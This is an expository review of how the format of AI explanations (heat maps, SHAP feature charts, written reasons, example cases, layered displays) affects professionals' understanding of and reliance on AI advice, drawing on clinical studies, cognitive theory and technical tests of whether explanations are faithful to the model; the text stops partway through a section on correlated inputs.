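# How the Format of AI Explanations Affects Professional Users' Understanding and Reliance

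## The formats and how their effects are measured

Professionals in medicine, lending, hiring and other fields work with artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recommend a decision but leave the final choice to a person. Few users could follow the calculation behind a recommendation, so developers often attach an explanation, an account of why the system gave that output for that case. Explainable AI is the field that designs and tests these explanations. The *explanation format* is the form in which the reasons appear, as distinct from the reasons themselves. It may be a patch of colour on a scan, a bar chart, a few sentences or a handful of earlier cases.

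Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, say an explanation should point to the relevant evidence when the system is right and expose faulty reasoning when it is wrong. Users show *appropriate reliance* when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, *over-reliance* when they follow incorrect advice, and *under-reliance* when they reject correct advice. A *professional user* is someone who takes AI advice in work they have trained for, such as a doctor, an analyst or an air traffic controller. Most of the evidence on such users comes from medicine. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched five databases and found 82 studies that tested explanations from a working AI system on people with a relevant role or condition.

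### One patient, six displays

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough. A model receives her chest X-ray, blood tests and breathing rate, and estimates an 80% chance that she will need intensive care within two days. The doctor on duty could see this prediction in several formats.

With a bare score, the screen shows only "High risk, 80%". The doctor learns the conclusion and the model's confidence in it, but he can check the conclusion only by forming his own opinion and comparing the two. Experimenters often use this display as the control condition to measure what an explanation adds to the advice.

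A *heat map*, or saliency map, colours the regions of the X-ray that most influenced the output. Here a red patch covers the base of the right lung. This shows the doctor where to look, and he would have good reason to doubt the score if the patch were on a shoulder instead. It does not show him what the model found there, because pneumonia, fluid and a collapsed section of lung could all produce the same patch. The map also leaves out the blood tests and the breathing rate, however much they affected the score.

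A *feature chart* shows how each of those numbers affected the predicted risk, using bars that point one way for inputs that raised it and the other way for inputs that lowered it. The bar lengths often come from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction into one contribution per input. The doctor can see that fast breathing and C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation) raised the predicted risk and that healthy kidneys lowered it. The chart may not show whether a value is abnormal or getting worse. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a qualitative study with cardiovascular professionals, clinicians liked the quick overview that SHAP bars gave, but some wanted normal ranges and a better view of change over time. A long bar for C-reactive protein also does not mean that lowering the protein would make the patient safer, because the bar describes how the model calculated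 the risk, not how her illness works.

A *written explanation* gives reasons in sentences, which a template or a language model can produce. The doctor might read: "Dense shadow at the base of the right lung, probably pneumonia, with fast breathing and raised inflammation markers." Kayser and colleagues trained their chest X-ray system on similar sentences from real radiology reports, which link a finding to its evidence on the X-ray and include details such as location, size, severity and alternative diagnoses. The doctor can check the argument against the X-ray, but he cannot see how much each reason affected the result, or whether the explanation has anything to do with the calculation that produced the 80%.

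An *example-based explanation* shows similar past cases, such as five earlier patients with comparable X-rays and blood results, four of whom went to intensive care. The doctor can compare them with the current patient, but has to work out independently how the cases are similar and does not know what a different five would have shown.

A *layered explanation* starts with one line, such as "High risk, mainly because of fast breathing and a shadow in the right lung", and lets the doctor open the chart, the heat map or the earlier cases if he wants them. It can in principle contain everything in the other displays, but the doctor sees only what he opens, and many users may not open much. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly viewed the SHAP explanations in their scheduling system. An *interactive* explanation also lets the doctor act on it, for example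 by asking what the risk would be at a lower breathing rate. A *static* explanation appears all at once, and the user cannot expand, question or change it.

Experiments have compared similar formats. Kayser and colleagues gave 85 doctors and medical students AI advice on chest X-rays in four ways: alone, with a heat map, with text, and with both. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that a team from MIT, Stanford and Columbia compared four formats for skin diagnosis: a prediction with a confidence figure, similar images, heat maps, and text from a language model.

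### Format and content

A doctor who reads "dense shadow, probably pneumonia" has more information than a doctor who sees a red patch. If the first doctor makes better decisions, the reason may be the text format or just the extra information. Kayser and colleagues met this problem when they analysed ratings from three radiologists, who had scored the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Text carries more specific information than a heat map, so it has more room for both true and false statements. The researchers concluded that a given rating for a text was not directly comparable with the same rating for a heat map, and they modelled the two separately.

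A comparison of format alone would hold the content constant. The feature chart, for instance, could become the sentence "Breathing rate added 20 points, C-reactive protein added 15 and kidney function took away 5". *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) treats content and format as separate factors in healthcare. Other comparisons change both at once. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), for example, compared results alone with results plus SHAP and with a clinical explanation, which adds medical meaning that a SHAP chart lacks. A hospital could use such an experiment to learn which package its doctors accept more readily, but not to establish that text works better than a chart.

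Content also varies in quality. *Explanation correctness* is whether the statements are true of the patient. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation describes what actually produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. An explanation can have some of these qualities and lack others. Suppose the model has learned to react to the label of the portable X-ray machine, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. A heat map that marks the label in red would be faithful, but most doctors would find it absurd. A sentence about a dense shadow in the right lung might be correct and convincing even though the shadow played no part in the prediction.

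### Kinds of expertise

Expertise in a task is separate from expertise in AI. A senior radiologist may not know what the bars in a feature chart stand for. One clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said they did not know what a SHAP value is. Several participants found the axis labels and units unclear at first, but a brief explanation resolved this, and most then described the chart as intuitive.

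Professionals vary in their expertise at a given task. For a chest X-ray, the specialist is a radiologist, while an emergency doctor or a senior medical student is a trained non-specialist. Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited non-specialists with training in chest X-rays. They reasoned that such people know enough not to depend wholly on the system but are still likely to engage with it. The findings may not carry over to radiologists, who need less help. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* provides some evidence that this need matters. Health professionals with less expertise tended to find a decision tool more helpful, even without any explanation (a correlation of −0.48). However, this result concerns their opinions of the tool, and a doctor can find a tool helpful without making better decisions.

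Lay people are even less like professional users, but the studies that measure reliance most carefully mostly recruit them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay.

### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice. This combines agreement with correct advice, which should be high, and agreement with incorrect advice, which should be low, so researchers need to report the two separately. *Decision accuracy* is the share of final decisions that are correct. It was the most common objective measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, reported in 16 of the 22 studies.

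Agreement does not establish influence. If the doctor had already decided to call intensive care before he saw the score, his agreement reveals nothing about what the AI did to him. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes this point in general terms: nobody can infer reliance when the user's first decision already matches the advice. Many experiments therefore ask for one decision before the advice and another after it. In a yes-or-no task where the first decision and the advice differ, four outcomes are possible. When the AI is right, the user can switch to its answer or persist in an error. When the AI is wrong, the user can keep a correct answer or give it up. Two ratios summarise them:

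- relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ (switches to correct advice + refusals of correct advice)
- relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ (correct first answers kept + correct first answers given up)

Suppose a doctor is initially wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 12 of them. His relative AI reliance is 12/20, or 0.6. If he is initially right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps his answer in 7 of them, his relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 0.7. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same two ratios to advice from language models.

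Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that this two-step design may lead people to cling to their first answer, and that many real jobs do not involve an independent decision before the AI's advice arrives. An experiment that shows the advice from the start is closer to such jobs, but it cannot distinguish users who were influenced by the advice from those who would have given the same answer anyway. Definitions of over-reliance also vary. Raees and Papangelis compare how two schools of measurement classify each sequence of events. The schools differ on the user who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and ends up wrong. The older school counts this as over-reliance, while the newer one leaves the case out, so over-reliance rates from two papers can cover different sets of cases.

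When the answer is a number and not a yes or no, researchers can use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the woman's risk at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 80%, and revises his own to 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means he kept his original estimate, and 1 means he adopted the model's. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains why the formula has to include the initial estimate. A final estimate of 76% is equally close to the model's 80% wherever the doctor started, but the weight of advice is 0.9 if he started at 40% and 0 if he started at 76%.

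*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the ratio can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. For example, a doctor who goes from 78% to 84% after advice of 80% scores 3, although the estimate moved only six percentage points. More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure whether the advice was good. A weight of 0.9 is welcome only when the model is right and is dangerous otherwise, so a rise in the average shows only that an explanation made the advice more persuasive.

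### Measuring understanding and trust

One way to test understanding is to ask users to predict the model's output. The experimenter shows them some cases with explanations, then asks what the model will output for new cases. A doctor who understands the system should be able to predict when it will rate a patient as high risk, even if he disagrees with the rating. Kayser and colleagues regard this test as arguably the closest available proxy for full transparency, but see limited use for it in radiology, where the predictions are highly nuanced and the explanations complex.

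Questionnaires are easier to run, and ask users to rate, usually on a scale of agreement, how much they trust the system or feel they understand it. These ratings bear on whether people will accept a tool, but they are a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, and that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affect the decision. For example, a hurried doctor may well follow a system he distrusts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated only weakly (0.26) with how often they used the AI's explanation in their final decision, accounting for about 7% of the variation.

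Preference is also an unreliable measure of understanding. Kayser and colleagues cite earlier work by Peter Hase and others in which users' preferences among explanations did not correlate with their ability to predict the model's behavior. Counting how often people look at an explanation doesn't show whether they understand it either. The nurse-scheduling study recorded viewing but did not test whether the nurses interpreted the rankings of inputs correctly.

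### Why results must be split by whether the AI was right

In a hypothetical example, an AI advises doctors on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 70. Without an explanation, the doctors follow 80% of the correct advice and 50% of the incorrect advice. An explanation raises both rates by 5 percentage points. Some counts below include half cases because they are averages over many doctors.

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
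|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (of 70) | 56 | 59.5 | +3.5 |
| Incorrect advice followed (of 30) | 15 | 16.5 | +1.5 |
| Incorrect advice rejected (of 30) | 15 | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 71 | 73 | +2 |

The doctors gain 3.5 correct decisions and make 1.5 new errors, so average accuracy rises by 2 points. But they are no better at telling good advice from bad, which reporting only accuracy would hide. The gap between their agreement with correct and with incorrect advice remains 30 points, and over-reliance has grown from 50% to 55% of the wrong advice. If the explanation persuaded them to follow all the advice, their accuracy would be 70%, lower than where they began.

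The more accurate the AI in an experiment, the more an explanation that merely persuades users to agree with it appears to improve their average decision accuracy. If *p* is the AI's accuracy as a fraction, a uniform rise in agreement of *d* points changes decision accuracy by *d* × (2*p* − 1). A 5-point rise in agreement therefore adds 2 points of accuracy when *p* is 0.7, 4 points when it is 0.9, and nothing when it is 0.5. Schoeffer and colleagues derive the same slope for users who cannot distinguish correct from incorrect advice, and show that such users' expected accuracy never exceeds that of the AI working alone.

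Equal accuracy can also come from opposite behaviour. In a hypothetical example from Schoeffer and colleagues, users of an AI that is right 70% of the time start with 50% agreement and 50% accuracy. One explanation cuts their agreement to 30% and another raises it to 90%, and accuracy reaches 60% in both cases. With the first explanation, users reject all the wrong advice but also much of the right advice. With the second, they accept all the wrong advice and overrule the AI only when it is right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It formally divides their shortfall into a part due to following the AI too much or too little overall and a part due to not distinguishing the cases where they should follow it from those where they should not.

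The results of a recent experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), look much like the invented table. Written explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Appropriate reliance over all cases rose, but the effect of explanations on adherence did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against interpreting the gain as an improved ability to tell correct advice from incorrect.

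An average can also hide harm. In the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, accuracy over all the X-rays did not differ significantly among the four displays. But when the AI was wrong, the doctors and students were less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone or both.

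## What theories of pictures, text and expertise predict

Much of the theory relevant to explanation formats comes from research on physics problems, business charts and textbooks, where the diagram or text is normally accurate. But AI advice can be wrong, and two more recent theories concern whether an explanation helps the user detect the error.

### Pictures, text and the task

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two displays *informationally equivalent* if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. The displays are also *computationally equivalent* if any conclusion that is quick and easy to draw from one is quick and easy to draw from the other. A list of sentences and a diagram may contain the same information without being computationally equivalent, because a reader goes through a list in order, while a diagram groups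 information by location.

Their first example was a physics problem with three pulleys, two weights and several ropes. They wrote it as a list of formal statements and counted how many a simple solver would have to examine. The solver made seven inferences and examined statements 138 times, often to find a fact from much earlier in the list or to confirm that no other rope held a weight. With the same facts arranged by location, it made the same seven inferences but never had more than two neighbouring places to look. These counts come from a model of problem solving, not from an experiment on people.

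A feature chart should have a similar advantage over the same numbers in sentences. If a model used 30 inputs, a doctor could spot the longest bar in a chart immediately, but would have to read all 30 sentences to find the largest number in text. With three inputs the difference would be negligible. A heat map also marks the place on the X-ray, whereas a doctor who reads "base of the right lung" has to find it. When the content is the same, a picture should therefore be faster than text for finding or comparing things, but it should not help a doctor who has already found a shadow judge whether it is pneumonia.

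The reader also has to know how to use the diagram. Anyone can see the pieces on a chessboard, but only a trained player sees an open file, a line of empty squares running towards the opponent. Larkin and Simon argue that physics students who have not learned to draw conclusions from diagrams will find them largely useless. A SHAP chart would likewise be of little use to a doctor who has not learned to read it.

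Iris Vessey, an information-systems researcher, proposed in her 1991 theory of *cognitive fit* that when a display matches the task, users can solve the problem without first transforming the information (quoted in TheorizeIt's *Cognitive fit theory*). The theory predicts that graphs suit spatial tasks and tables suit symbolic ones. *Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991) tested this idea by showing participants a year of deposits and withdrawals as a graph or a table, and *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces these materials. Seeing when withdrawals overtook deposits is a spatial task, which should be easier with the graph, while reading the exact withdrawals for April is a symbolic task, which should be easier with the table. Participants preferred tables, but the researchers advised designers to fit displays to the task rather than to managers' preferences.

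Later work extended the theory to maps. In *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, people decided faster and more accurately with a map than with a table when the task depended on which areas were next to each other. However, "picture" is too broad a category for reliable predictions. In *Presentation of Multiattribute Data*, Umananth and Vessey (1991) found that schematic faces, whose features stand for data values, worked better than graphs or tables when there was more information to take in. Graphs and tables did not differ significantly.

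If cognitive fit theory is right, no explanation format is best for everything. The emergency doctor with the 80% score may want to know where the abnormality is, which input affected the score most, and whether the C-reactive protein is above normal. A heat map suits the first question, a chart the second, and a number or sentence the third. An experiment that records only his final decision could find no difference between formats even if each is best for one of these questions. Researchers also have to classify the task before seeing the results, because classifying it afterward would let them make almost any finding fit the theory.

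In the educational psychologist Richard Mayer's theory of *multimedia learning*, people process words and pictures through separate channels of limited capacity, and understand more when they connect the two. In his experiments, students typically learned how something works, such as a pump or a lightning storm, and then tried to solve new problems about it. They generally did better with words and pictures than with words alone, especially when the words were next to the part of the picture they described. Redundant or distracting material could reduce the benefit. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, quote a complaint from 1992 that a large literature had shown pictures helping readers, but researchers still had no clear idea of the mental processes involved.

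For AI advice, Mayer's work suggests that a sentence about a shadow should be more useful beside the marked region than on its own. A sentence that merely repeats the heat map, such as "the model focused on the right lung", should take time to read without adding much. But Mayer's students were learning accurate material for a later test, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient using material that may be wrong.

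### How much to show, and to whom

People can hold only a few things in working memory at once. Novices benefit from detailed guidance because it supplies knowledge they lack. Experts already have that knowledge, so they spend effort reading the guidance and reconciling it with what they know. The psychologist Slava Kalyuga and his colleagues called this the *expertise reversal effect*, in which the teaching method that is better for novices becomes worse for more advanced learners. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* cautions that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, not high-level professional expertise.

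A senior radiologist can be a novice at reading a SHAP chart. A note on what the bars mean would help her, while a paragraph on the signs of pneumonia would slow her down. A data scientist might need the paragraph but not the note. An experiment that sorts participants only by years in medicine could therefore miss how expertise affects which explanations help.

The predicted reversal requires novices to do better with the long explanation than with the short one, and experts to do worse with it. Showing that experts benefit less is not enough, since they may gain little from a long explanation simply because they make few mistakes without it.

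Layered explanations can avoid the problem by letting each user choose how much to read, an approach designers call *progressive disclosure*. Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, gave a well-known rule for data displays: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand." He had rediscovered this rule in ten projects. It summarizes design experience rather than experimental findings, and he called it only a starting point.

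Shneiderman was writing about collections of up to tens of thousands of items, too many to read in full. In his scheme, users look at details once they have narrowed the collection to a few dozen items, and many AI explanations are already shorter than that. Layering may still help a mixed group of users if experts stop early and novices read on, but this depends on users knowing when they need more. A doctor convinced by a wrong one-line reason has little cause to open the layer that would expose the mistake, so experiments on layered displays need to include wrong advice.

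### Whether the user can check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. If an AI says only that there is a way through a maze, the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws its path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route. If the line does cross a wall, the AI's claim may still be true, because another path may exist.

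Many professional tasks are harder to check. A feature chart shows which inputs raised a patient's score, but not whether she will need intensive care, which depends partly on things neither the doctor nor the model can observe. At best, such an explanation may reveal a flaw, as when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. Even this often doesn't help. The model may be wrong for a credible reason, so the user notices no flaw. When the user does notice one, the model's answer may still be correct. The user may then wrongly reject it, and in any case has to solve the problem from scratch.

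To support the argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies and checked each for *complementary performance*, meaning that a person with an AI does better than either alone. In 21 results, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not achieve complementary performance. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team achieved it. In the other three, the team achieved it without a verifiable explanation, but teams that saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence also achieved it.

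The five successes came from maze solving and question answering. The one clinical study in the list, on sepsis treatment, was among the 21 failures. The pattern fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could help doctors reject bad advice and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone.

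On this account, format matters only if it makes checking easier. Highlighting a passage from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify where Einstein was born, but highlighting phrases in a film review is not enough to establish whether the review is favourable. Checking also becomes harder when the user has to compare alternatives. When a user wants to know which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect little benefit from showing only the path to the AI's choice, but expect showing the shortest paths to all three to help. By analogy, a doctor deciding between pneumonia, fluid and a collapsed section of lung would need evidence about each.

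Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A reason that played no part in the model's calculation can still be useful if a doctor can check it against the X-ray. Faithfulness may matter more over time, as users learn what the system can and cannot do.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Even when users can check an answer, they may decide not to. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that users weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing the task alone, checking the advice or simply accepting it. In five experiments, 731 crowd workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the experiments, a simulated AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall, so a careful reader could always find the mistake.

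A highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving the problem alone took the most effort. It made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected a reduction in medium ones too. When they wrote the path out in words, such as "left, up, right", over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path in both medium and large mazes, and no different from over-reliance with no explanation.

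The words and the line described the same path, so this is close to a test of format alone. The result agrees with Larkin and Simon's analysis, since a reader of the words has to map every step onto the maze. In an exploratory test with 15 participants, the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to 0%. Over-reliance was also lower when a correct answer earned participants 50 cents instead of one cent.

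A simple calculation illustrates the choice. A user who wants to save time should check the advice when:

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose an AI is wrong in 30% of cases, a check reveals half of its errors, and each missed error wastes 10 minutes. Checking saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5 minutes per case, so a check that takes half a minute is worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, checking saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.1 minutes per case, and the same check is not worthwhile. Over 1,000 such cases, the user would spend 500 minutes on checks to catch 10 of the 20 errors and save 100 minutes. A half-minute check breaks even at an error rate of 10%.

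If nothing else changes, a more accurate AI therefore gives professionals less reason to read its explanations, and a larger share of its remaining errors will go unnoticed. Accepting its advice without reading the explanation may still be sensible. In Fok and Weld's example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, so the person should follow the AI when uncertain, even though it will occasionally be wrong. The usual definition of over-reliance counts following wrong advice as a mistake, even if the decision was reasonable. Fok and Weld propose *strategy-graded* reliance, which judges the decision by whether the user had good reason to expect the AI to do better.

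Format affects both how long it takes to check an answer and how likely the check is to find an error. If a clearer display cut the check to three seconds (0.05 minutes), checking would be worthwhile even at the 2% error rate. A long, fluent paragraph could make checking less worthwhile if it took more time to read and made wrong answers sound plausible. The harm an error does also matters. At the same 2% error rate, a half-minute check would be worthwhile if an error wasted 100 minutes, and a missed diagnosis can do far more harm than that.

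The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads the user to reject correct advice. It also assumes the user knows how often the AI is wrong, though he may have to guess. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to high-stakes work, where professionals may weigh drawbacks and benefits differently. They also note that SHAP charts, unlike their maze paths, do not necessarily show whether a prediction is correct.

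### Rival predictions

- If Larkin and Simon are right, pictures should be faster than text with the same content when users have to find or compare things, and the advantage should grow with the number of items.
- Cognitive fit implies that the best format changes with the task.
- Mayer's work favours text beside the relevant part of a picture over text alone, unless the two merely repeat each other.
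- Under expertise reversal, detail that helps novices should make experts perform worse.
- Shneiderman's rule favours a short reason with optional detail over a full static explanation.
- Fok and Weld expect little benefit from any format that does not make the answer easier to verify.
- The cost-benefit account predicts that easily checked explanations will reduce over-reliance most on difficult tasks, and that users will check less as the AI becomes more accurate.

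## Technical tests of whether explanations describe the model

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the model or its inputs and measuring what happens, usually without involving users. The tests they can run depend on how the software makes each explanation.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method behind many medical heat maps, including those that Kayser and colleagues showed to doctors. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns. The last scanning layer produces a stack of *feature maps*. Each map is a coarse grid with high numbers where the network has detected a particular pattern. The software then takes three steps:

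1. For every cell of every map, it calculates the *gradient*, which is how fast the score for a finding such as pneumonia would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each map, which gives one weight per map.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative results to zero.

In symbols:

weight of a map = average over its cells of (change in score ÷ change in cell)

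heat in a cell = max(0, weight₁ × map₁ + weight₂ × map₂ + …)

Suppose a network has only two maps, one that responds to dense shadow and has a weight of 0.5, and one that responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.3. Over the base of the right lung, the maps have values of 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Over the left lung, the values are 0 and 5, which gives −1.5, and the software displays this as zero. The clear left lung lowered the pneumonia score, but the doctor sees no colour there. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values so that the colour marks only the evidence for a finding.

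The result is also coarse. The network that Kayser and colleagues used has feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers about 2% of the X-ray. The smooth edge of a red patch comes from enlarging this grid, not from finer detail in the network.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks that any heat map should pass in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heat map that depends on that learning should change. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. If a heat map for medical scans looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

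Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed as the network was randomised, as they should. Guided Backprop, which produces sharp, attractive outlines, hardly changed however much of the network was random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures. With two other methods, the bird in a test photograph remained recognisable after several rounds of randomisation, even though the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map. People looking at the pictures could easily have missed this difference.

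*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the first check depends on the images, so these results do not give a permanent ranking of the methods. Both plain gradients and Guided Backprop passed in tasks where each image contained several objects but only one determined the label. Passing the check is also a low standard. Grad-CAM passed, which means that its maps depend on the network's weights, but they could still mark the wrong regions.

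### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

In Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. The researchers then compared these outlines with heat maps from seven methods and with outlines from a separate group of radiologists. They used two measures:

- *Overlap* is the area that both outlines share, divided by the area that either covers.
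- *Hit rate* is how often the hottest point of the map, or the point a radiologist chose as most representative, falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap was on average 27% worse than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, overlap was 76% worse. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on overlap, though not on hit rate.

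A map can disagree with radiologists and still be faithful to the network. The network was very good at recognising X-rays that showed support devices such as tubes (an area under the curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect), yet the map's hottest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have marked the wrong area, or it may have correctly shown that the network was relying on a shortcut elsewhere in the image instead of the device. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily tell which had happened.

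### Hiding parts of the image

A more direct test is to hide part of an image and measure how the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, argues that a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. However, covering a region with a grey square may change the output simply because the network was not trained on images with grey squares. Researchers have developed more natural ways to fill the hidden region, but medical imaging studies do not yet commonly use the masking technique suited to vision transformers, a newer type of network.

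Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, applied this test to vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. Heat maps for these models often show *attention*, the weight that the model places on each part of the image while it produces the answer. The researchers divided each X-ray into a grid, usually of 256 squares, hid one square at a time and calculated:

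effect of a square = model's margin for its answer with the whole image − margin with the square hidden

For three versions of MedGemma, a medical model, the correlation between a square's heat and its effect on the answer ranged from −0.17 to −0.05, so squares with more heat mattered slightly less, if anything. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.14 on the first set, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so the image had almost no influence for a heat map to show. These results suggest that the maps contain little information about which parts of the image the model used.

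The result does not necessarily apply to Grad-CAM maps of ordinary X-ray classifiers. Two such classifiers did better than chance on the study's localisation tests, but by a modest margin. The map for one of them, a DenseNet, had 21% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as the best MedGemma map.

### Whether a heat map can warn of errors

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation check on both networks, but its hit rate on 520 findings from Stanford was at most 57.5%, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

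Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive results were wrong, so a warning sign would have been valuable. The researchers measured how far each map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of heat on the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

At the training hospital, when a correct positive from the convolutional network was randomly paired with an incorrect one, the correct one had higher enrichment 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. It had higher model confidence 65% of the time. Adding enrichment to a warning system that already used confidence never improved this figure by more than about one percentage point at any site, and in Hanoi it made the system worse for this network. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer errors in Hanoi.

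Part of the explanation is mathematical. Many networks, including this one, calculate a score by averaging each feature map and adding up the weighted averages. The order of these operations makes no difference, so, apart from a constant:

score = average over cells of (weight₁ × map₁ + weight₂ × map₂ + …)

The expression in brackets is the heat map before the software removes negative values. The map therefore spreads the score over the image, and since the doctor already has the score, only the location of the heat could be new information. Enrichment is a crude measure of location, because a map can lie entirely on the chest and still mark the wrong lung, though a radiologist might notice this. Even so, a heat map can depend on everything the network learned and still do little to help find the network's mistakes.

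### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the model's average prediction for a reference group, and divides the difference between the baseline and the patient's prediction among the inputs:

prediction = baseline + contribution₁ + contribution₂ + …

For the woman in the emergency department, suppose the baseline is 50%. Breathing rate adds 20 points, C-reactive protein adds 15 and kidney function subtracts 5, so 50 + 20 + 15 − 5 = 80%.

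To find these contributions, the software adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order. An input's contribution is the average change in the prediction when its turn comes. Until then, the software fills the gap with values from reference patients and averages the predictions. The model might give these results:

| Inputs known | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Breathing rate | 60% |
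| C-reactive protein | 55% |
| Both | 85% |

Breathing rate adds 10 points if it comes before C-reactive protein and 30 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the possible orders, so its contribution is (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20. C-reactive protein adds either 5 or 25, so its contribution is 15. Kidney function lowers the prediction by 5 points in every order, which brings the total to 80%.

The doctor sees a 20-point bar for breathing rate, but fast breathing alone would have added only 10 points. The other 10 are its share of an extra 20 points that the model adds only when both values are high, which a standard chart does not show. The bars also depend on the reference group. A moderately raised C-reactive protein may increase the predicted risk when the reference group is all emergency patients, but reduce it when the group is patients already in intensive care.

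### Correlated inputs and causes

Filling the gaps is harder when inputs rise and fall together. In a hypothetical hospital, fast breathing always goes with low blood oxygen. The model receives both values but uses only breathing rate, which adds 20 points. There are two common ways to fill a gap, and they produce different charts:

- If the software draws on all the reference patients, breathing rate gets 20 points and oxygen gets none. This matches the model's calculation, but the software has to combine fast breathing with normal oxygen, and the hospital has no such patients.
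- If the software draws only on patients who resemble this one, knowing her oxygen is as good as knowing her breathing rate. Each input gets 10 points, and the chart has a bar for an input that the model ignores.

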